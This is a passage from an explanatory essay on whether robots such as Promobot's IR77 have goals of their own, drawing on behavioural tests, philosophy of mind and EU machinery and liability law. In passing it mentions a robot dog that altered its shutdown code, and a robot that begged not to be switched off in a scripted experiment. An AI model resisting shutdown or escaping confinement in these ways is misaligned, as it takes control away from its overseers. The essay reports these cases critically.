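|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random roaming | Reaches that side first in about 1 run in 4 | No change | No change | Finds the longer way only by chance |
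| Light-seeking | Heads for the new door | Heads for the lamp | No change | Stays near the panel, where the light is |
| Stored route | Heads for the old door | No change | No change | Repeats its movement against the panel |
| Leaving as a means | Heads for the new door | No change | Goes to the target and stays inside | Takes the longer way if the task is worth the detour |
| Leaving as a goal | Heads for the new door | No change | Still leaves | Takes the longer way |

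No single change distinguishes all five explanations. Moving the door shows whether the robot is following a stored route, but only moving the lamp by itself shows whether it is seeking light. Only putting the target inside shows whether leaving is a means or the goal itself. Getting round an obstacle in the doorway does not prove that a robot has a goal, because one with a simple touch reflex, like Walter's tortoises, may do the same.

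A real robot may also fall between two rows. In one test, Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between the model and its target, and the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The model mostly treated the key as a means, but it also picked up the key for some other reason, perhaps because keys lead to progress in so many games. A robot that still went out in 17 per cent of runs after its dock had moved inside would need a similarly mixed explanation.

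The keepers could also turn the whole pen by 90 degrees. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their grids and found no significant difference in the model's performance. If a robot still headed towards the same end of the building after the turn, it would probably be responding to something outside the pen, such as a noise.

### Eight runs and a lamp

Suppose the keepers move the open door, with the lamp, in eight runs, using each side twice in random order. The robot heads for the open door in seven of them. A roaming robot would do so 25 per cent of the time, and let us say that a robot seeking the exit would do so 90 per cent of the time. The *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the result is under the two explanations, is:

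$$\frac{0.9^7\times 0.1}{0.25^7\times 0.75}\approx 1{,}045$$

The exact figure of 90 per cent matters little, since the ratio would still be about 540 at 70 per cent. MEG expresses nearly the same evidence on a logarithmic scale. Eight runs at 0.87 each add up to about 7, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1,070. This is slightly higher than the ratio at 90 per cent because MEG uses the best-fitting level of skill. A robot with a stored route to one side would have gone to the open door in only two of the eight runs.

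Light-seeking predicts the result as well as exit-seeking does, because the light came through the open door every time, so even a ratio of 1,000 is not conclusive. Suppose the keepers began by giving random roaming a probability of 90 per cent, light-seeking 9 per cent and exit-seeking 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, they multiply each probability by how likely the result was under that explanation, then rescale so that the three add up to 100 per cent.

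After the eight runs, the experimenters move the lamp to a closed side for two more runs, and the robot goes to the open door both times. If a robot that was seeking the light headed for the lamp 90 per cent of the time and divided its errors evenly among the other sides, it would go to the door in about 3 per cent of such runs.

| Explanation | At the start | After 8 runs with the lamp at the open door | After 2 more runs with the lamp elsewhere |
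|---|---|---|---|
| Random roaming | 90% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Light-seeking | 9% | 89% | 1.2% |
| Exit-seeking | 1% | 10% | 98% |

The first eight runs, with the lamp at the open door, nearly ruled out random roaming but left light-seeking nine times as probable as exit-seeking, the same ratio as at the start. Two runs with the lamp elsewhere then made exit-seeking more probable than light-seeking. A thousand more runs with the lamp at the open door would not have changed the ratio, because a robot with either goal would behave the same way in them.

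The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the robot learned between runs, or if a keeper always stood near the open door, the eight runs would be weaker evidence than they seem. "Exit-seeking" also covers both leaving as a means and leaving as a goal. To tell these apart, the keepers would next have to put the dock inside.

### What would settle the Promobot claim

Promobot's co-founder said that IR77 kept moving towards the exit after two changes to its software. There is no report that anyone moved the exit, a light or the robot's destination, or offered it another way out, so his claim doesn't test any of the predictions in the first table. In an unchanged room, the robot could keep heading for the exit because it was following a stored route, seeking light, or leaving either as a means to something else or as a goal in itself. Even a robot that roamed at random could seem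 to do this if the company noticed only the runs that ended near the door.

The software changes support the idea of a learned goal less than they may seem to. A trained controller stores such a goal in its parameters, so if the engineers really replaced those, the goal should have gone too. Retraining could have produced the same goal again, but any sister robots trained in the same way should then also have headed for the exit. If the behavior persisted after a complete rewrite, that would therefore suggest a cause that the engineers had not changed.

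Ordinary records could settle much of this. A log of motor commands and any remote-control signals would show whether IR77 drove itself into the street. If its navigation software used destinations, the destination set just before each exit would show whether a person or another program had sent it there. Comparing the commanded wheel speeds with the measured ones would reveal a dragging wheel. Comparing copies of the software from before and after each rewrite would show what had stayed the same.

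The company would also need to release the position records from every run of IR77 and its sister robots, including the uneventful ones. But even complete records might not distinguish between two explanations if the exit, the brightest light and the robot's destination all lay in the same direction. If the software still exists, engineers could load it onto a similar robot and run the experiment with four doors. If the results consistently matched the last row, they would be the first good evidence that the robot had a goal of leaving.

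### Why the list of explanations matters

Even that result would depend on which explanations the experimenters had considered. Orseau and his co-authors tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Their test strongly favoured the agent description when they allowed an agent to change its goal along the way, but it favoured the device description of the same path when they did not.

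The answer also depends on what researchers choose to measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any controller without randomness gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of making exactly the movements it makes. Kenton and colleagues show that a system with an actor and a critic, like the CoinRun program, counts as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

Even a thermostat can pass the weaker tests. If it always heats when the room is too cold and never when the room is too warm, its MEG score for keeping the right temperature is 0.69, the same as the score of the mouse that always finds the cheese. Orseau and his co-authors place it on the borderline between agent and device because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. It fails only when someone changes what its actions do, as in the cooler example.

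*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves limits on what anyone can infer from behaviour. Arghal and colleagues summarise the result as showing that inferring a goal becomes less reliable when the agent's internal model differs from its real surroundings, or when conditions change. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the field still lacks definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure them.

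The first table does not rule out a robot that simply drives towards the most open space its laser scanner detects. Like a robot with the goal of leaving, it would head for a newly opened door, ignore the lamp and leave even with its dock inside. After bumping into the clear panel, it might well turn towards the longer way out. To distinguish the two robots, the keepers would have to think of this explanation and attach a long dead-end tunnel to one side of the pen. A robot with the goal of leaving that could detect that the tunnel was closed would choose the open door, while the other would drive into the tunnel.

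## Would such goals be the robot's own?

Suppose the charger robot passed every test with the four doors. The claim that it "has the goal" of reaching the door could still mean several things. It could mean that people can predict the robot's movements well by assuming it is trying to reach the door. It could mean that something inside the robot represents the door and steers the robot there. Or it could mean that the goal belongs to the robot and not to its makers.

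Ordinary machines show that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Braitenberg's vehicle with crossed wires is easy to predict if we treat it as seeking light, but no part of it represents a bright place it has yet to reach. The setting on a thermostat's dial does represent a temperature the room may not have reached, but the householder chose it. Similarly, the robots that followed Erbai had a destination stored in their software, but Mao Feifei had put it there.

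The charger robot is a harder case because nobody chose the door as its goal. Its designers wanted it to reach the charger. That doesn't prove that the door is the robot's own goal, because a goal that nobody intended need not belong to anybody. Similarly, a misprint that turns "now" into "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but readers don't attribute the new meaning to the printing press.

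### Goals as good predictions

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued from 1971 onwards that people predict things in three ways. They can use physics, for example to work out how far a robot will roll down a slope. They can assume that the robot works as designed, so that it will drive to its dock when someone presses the dock button. Or they can treat it as a rational agent, which Dennett called the *intentional stance*. They ask what the robot ought to believe, given its sensors and surroundings, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then they predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Most chess players can predict in this way that a chess program will take an undefended queen, even though hardly anyone can trace the program's calculations.

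Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and goals. By this standard, a lectern has no goals, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know. The tests that compare an agent with a list of reactions apply a similar idea quantitatively.

Ned Block, another American philosopher, raised a serious difficulty in 1981 with an imagined machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table that people had prepared. The machine would behave intelligently, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table. A robot could likewise find its way to a door by looking up each movement. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict its behavior perfectly, although nothing inside the robot would be working out how to get anywhere.

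Dennett replied that nobody could build such a table. A robot with ten on-off sensors has 1,024 possible readings. If its next move depended on the last ten readings, the table would need $1{,}024^{10}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$. A real machine that handles that many cases must use something far more compact, and Dennett was willing to call parts of it representations of the machine's goals and surroundings.

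His reply works less well for simple robots. If the robot reacts only to its latest reading, the table needs just 1,024 entries and fits on a very cheap chip. We can therefore learn little about what is inside a machine as simple as Gaak by successfully predicting its behaviour. Researchers found evidence of an inner goal in the maze network and the robot arm model π0.5 by altering the network's activity and seeing the behaviour change.

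### Borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle thought that a machine could pass any test of prediction and still have no goals of its own. His argument concerns *intentionality*, the philosophical term for being about something. A shopping list is about milk only because the people who write and read it can think about milk, so its intentionality is *derived* from theirs. A thought of milk is about milk without anyone having to interpret it, so its intentionality is *original*, or "intrinsic", as Searle usually put it.

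Searle held from 1980 that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who program and use the computer. Erbai's "home" fits this description very well, because it meant whatever Mao had decided.

The charger robot is harder to classify. Its makers never meant it to go to the door, so that goal could not have come from them. Searle had another category for such cases, "as-if" intentionality. Water runs downhill as if it wanted to reach the bottom, but it wants nothing. On his view, the robot would drive to the door as if it wanted to get there, without actually wanting to.

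Dennett answered in 1987 with a thought experiment in which someone who wants to see the 25th century builds a robot to carry their hibernation capsule. For some 400 years the robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots without instructions. It will need plans that its builder never thought of, and some of them may go against the builder's wishes. By Searle's reasoning, all of its goals are still borrowed from the builder. But natural selection produced human beings in a similar way, as vehicles that carry genes into the next generation, so the same reasoning would make our goals borrowed too.

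Searle rejected the comparison because natural selection has no intentions from which ours could derive. He thought that brains produce original intentionality through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that running a program could never be enough to produce it. But he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

This preserves the distinction, but makes it depend on the robot's physical make-up rather than on who built it or why. Searle never specified which powers of the brain a machine would need. Neither watching the robot at the door nor asking its designers what they meant can settle the matter.

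### Something at stake

A different tradition starts from living things. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must meet three conditions. It must separate itself from its surroundings by its own activity, without needing an observer to define the boundary. It must be a source of its interactions with the world, like a swimming fish and unlike a drifting leaf. Its actions must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own continued existence. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, because it uses the sugar to rebuild the body it swims with.

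A robot vacuum fails the last condition. If it misses the dust, its owner is disappointed, but nothing happens to the vacuum. A robot with a flat battery, even one that depended on finding energy, as Gaak and Walter's tortoises did, stays intact and works again once somebody charges it. A bacterium without energy, by contrast, soon loses the structures it would need to start again.

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio asked how to build a machine that has something at stake. They noted that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials with sensors throughout. The robots would monitor their own condition and keep it within the limits they need to continue working. They suggested that such a machine might acquire a source of motivation and an equivalent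 of feeling.

An engineer might object that she can write "stay below 60 degrees" into a reward function as easily as "collect dust", so the first goal is no more the robot's own than the second. Defenders can answer that the temperature standard comes from what the robot needs to keep working. An overheated robot breaks down whether or not the reward function mentions temperature, but a dirty floor does it no harm. This answer is incomplete, because a car engine also breaks down when it overheats, and nobody thinks the engine is trying to stay cool. Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore also require the system to regulate its interactions with its environment in a way that helps to keep it going.

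The self-maintenance view also has difficulty with some human goals. A hunger striker damages her body for a cause, yet the goal is plainly hers. Some defenders of the view reply that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves, since they last only as long as people practise them. By that standard, the charger robot's habit of driving to the door is probably not its own if its training is over. The numbers in its network then stay the same whether or not it drives there, so the habit doesn't depend on practice.

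The kind of robot that Man and Damasio describe would also be harder to confine. If its pen became too hot or ran out of power, the robot would have a reason to leave even if no designer had given it one.

None of this shows whether a robot feels anything. A chess program pursues a win, but few people think it enjoys winning. A completely paralysed patient may be in pain without doing anything an observer could call pursuing a goal. *Moral status*, which means that a being's interests count for their own sake, is a separate question. Many philosophers tie it to the capacity to suffer, while some think agency could be enough. On the first view, evidence that a robot had the goal of leaving would not by itself show that confinement harms it.

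### Why people see intention so readily

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another. When the large triangle was shut inside the rectangle and moved about against its walls, viewers saw someone trying to get out.

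The shapes had no controller, since the experimenters had moved them frame by frame. It is still sensible to remember the film as a chase, because that story is much shorter than a list of the shapes' positions. But a viewer is mistaken to treat this convenient description as a discovery about the triangle.

This mistake is easy to make with machines because, as Braitenberg observed, it is much harder to work out a mechanism from its behaviour than to invent one that behaves that way. The inventor of a light-seeking vehicle only has to connect a few wires and see what it does. An observer has to choose among many mechanisms that would produce the same path, and Braitenberg thought observers tend to guess one that is too complicated.

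Even the maker of a robot with a trained or evolved controller is in the observer's position. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) compares two imaginary office robots. One is a mail cart that follows a line painted on the floor, so the engineer who lays out the line can predict where it will go. The other evolved to clear rubbish at night, and it picks up 72 per cent of the items it finds. The customer is delighted and ready to buy it, but the engineer can't fully explain how it does the job.

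Ronald and Sipper trace the engineer's surprise to the difference between how a robot is designed and how people describe what it does. The design consists of sensor readings and motor commands, while people describe the result with words such as "pursues" and "captures". Ronald and Sipper call the behaviour *emergent* when an observer knows the design but still can't easily get from one description to the other. Their engineer is surprised every time he thinks hard about the robot, even when it is working perfectly. So if a robot's exit astonishes its keepers, this shows only that they could not derive its behaviour from what they knew of its design, not that the robot had a plan.

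A machine that talks makes the impression stronger. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* describes an experiment that Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology presented in 2007. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind for about eight minutes with an iCat, a small robot made by Philips. The researchers made the robot's suggestions either clever or poor, and its manner either agreeable (it asked whether it might make a suggestion) or disagreeable (it insisted that it was its turn).

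A voice on the intercom then told the participant to switch the robot off, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot begged not to be switched off. Participants hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds if their robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. If both groups heard the same warning, the threat of erasure can't explain this difference, though it may well explain some of the hesitation in each group. These two averages also don't separate the effect of cleverness from that of agreeableness, but the researchers reported that cleverness had a strong effect, particularly when the robot was agreeable.

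The robot's begging was not evidence that it wanted to stay switched on. Software calculated its suggestions for the game, and a person in the next room operated the robot. The participants were responding to a performance, much like the newspaper readers who later pleaded for IR77, if the letters the company attributed to them were real.

### A death penalty for Promobot

When Promobot's co-founder said the company might have to dismantle IR77, some reporters described this as an execution. Inverse's *Russia's Runaway Robot Might Get Put Down After It Escaped the Lab* says the robot's "captors" were considering the death penalty for its repeated escape attempts, but acknowledges that the robot wasn't programmed to seek freedom. Evertiq's *Skynet and the death penalties for robots* (2016) makes a similar joke.

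Companies routinely scrap faulty prototypes, but calling this a penalty presupposes that the robot could have understood the rule and kept it. It is also unclear whom the company would have punished. If the engineers had really replaced the robot's software twice, the robot that faced scrapping shared little more than its body with the one that first rolled into the street.

The joke does some harm because it draws attention away from the people involved. In Evertiq's version, an engineer went home and forgot to lock the door. The article names destroying the robot as the only solution, though locking the door would have been cheaper. The company could also have asked why a robot on a navigation test had no limit on how far it could go. Neither precaution depends on whether IR77 wanted to leave, but blaming the robot's love of freedom lets the company avoid explaining why it didn't take them.

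The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learned controllers create a *responsibility gap*. Manufacturers can't predict what a machine will do once it learns from experience, so it seems unfair to blame them for it, and blaming the machine makes no sense. But someone who can't predict which way a robot will go can still foresee that it may go somewhere unwelcome. A dog owner can know to shut the garden gate without knowing what her dog will chase. Ronald and Sipper argue similarly that because engineers have no theory for judging how far to trust an evolved design, they should test it much more rigorously than a conventional one before selling it, not least because surprises can lead to expensive lawsuits.

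### Who has to keep the robot in

European law puts the duty on people and companies, whatever the robot was steering towards. The most relevant safety rules are in the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Manufacturers must design the control system so that it doesn't make such a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". People must also be able to correct the machine at all times.

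Several other provisions read almost like a list of what supposedly went wrong in Perm:

- Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. Leaving a gate open is surely such an error.
- Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The robot dog that altered its shutdown code would have been in trouble here.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected enclosure, or detect people and obstacles near it, or both, depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment. A fence is therefore not always compulsory.
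- Where such a machine needs a remote supervisor, it must send alerts about dangerous situations and must not run while the supervisory function is off.
- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software, and the record of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

The five-year record exists only so that a manufacturer can prove its compliance to an authority that asks. Journalists checking a story like the alleged rewrites of IR77 would have no right to see the record.

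The rules protect health and safety, and each requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, so a small robot that ends up harmlessly under a hedge may not have broken any of them. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a controller that learned before its sale and never learns again. The European Union exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, and many household appliances.

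The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moves most of the technical duties for high-risk AI in machinery from the general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these duties so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

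If a robot gets out and hurts someone, a second law determines who pays. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (An official correction in May 2026 set this date, and some law firms still write "after 9 December".) Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect and that it caused the damage, but not that anybody was at fault (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026).

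A cleaning robot with a learned controller might leave a warehouse through a gate that an employee forgot to close and knock down a pedestrian, who then claims compensation from the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the pedestrian shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as the rule about its movement space. The court also presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after being ordered to do so. Even if neither applies, she may benefit from a presumption if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely.

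The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that manufacturers may come to use often for neural networks. It can't reduce what it owes her by pointing to the open gate, because a third party's act doesn't lower its liability to the victim, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the warehouse under national law. Her own carelessness could reduce her compensation. If the warehouse had substantially modified the robot without the manufacturer's involvement before putting it into service, the warehouse would also count as a manufacturer. The court can decide all of this without deciding whether the robot wanted to leave.

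Member states put a directive into effect by passing national laws, and they have been slow to do so. The deadline is 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its law by June. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland, although the Irish government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

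Neither law would have done much about IR77, even if Perm were in the European Union. The robot was a prototype on test, so the company might have claimed the exemption for research machines. The directive compensates people for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't compensate drivers for delays, such as the 40 minutes they spent behind the stationary robot.
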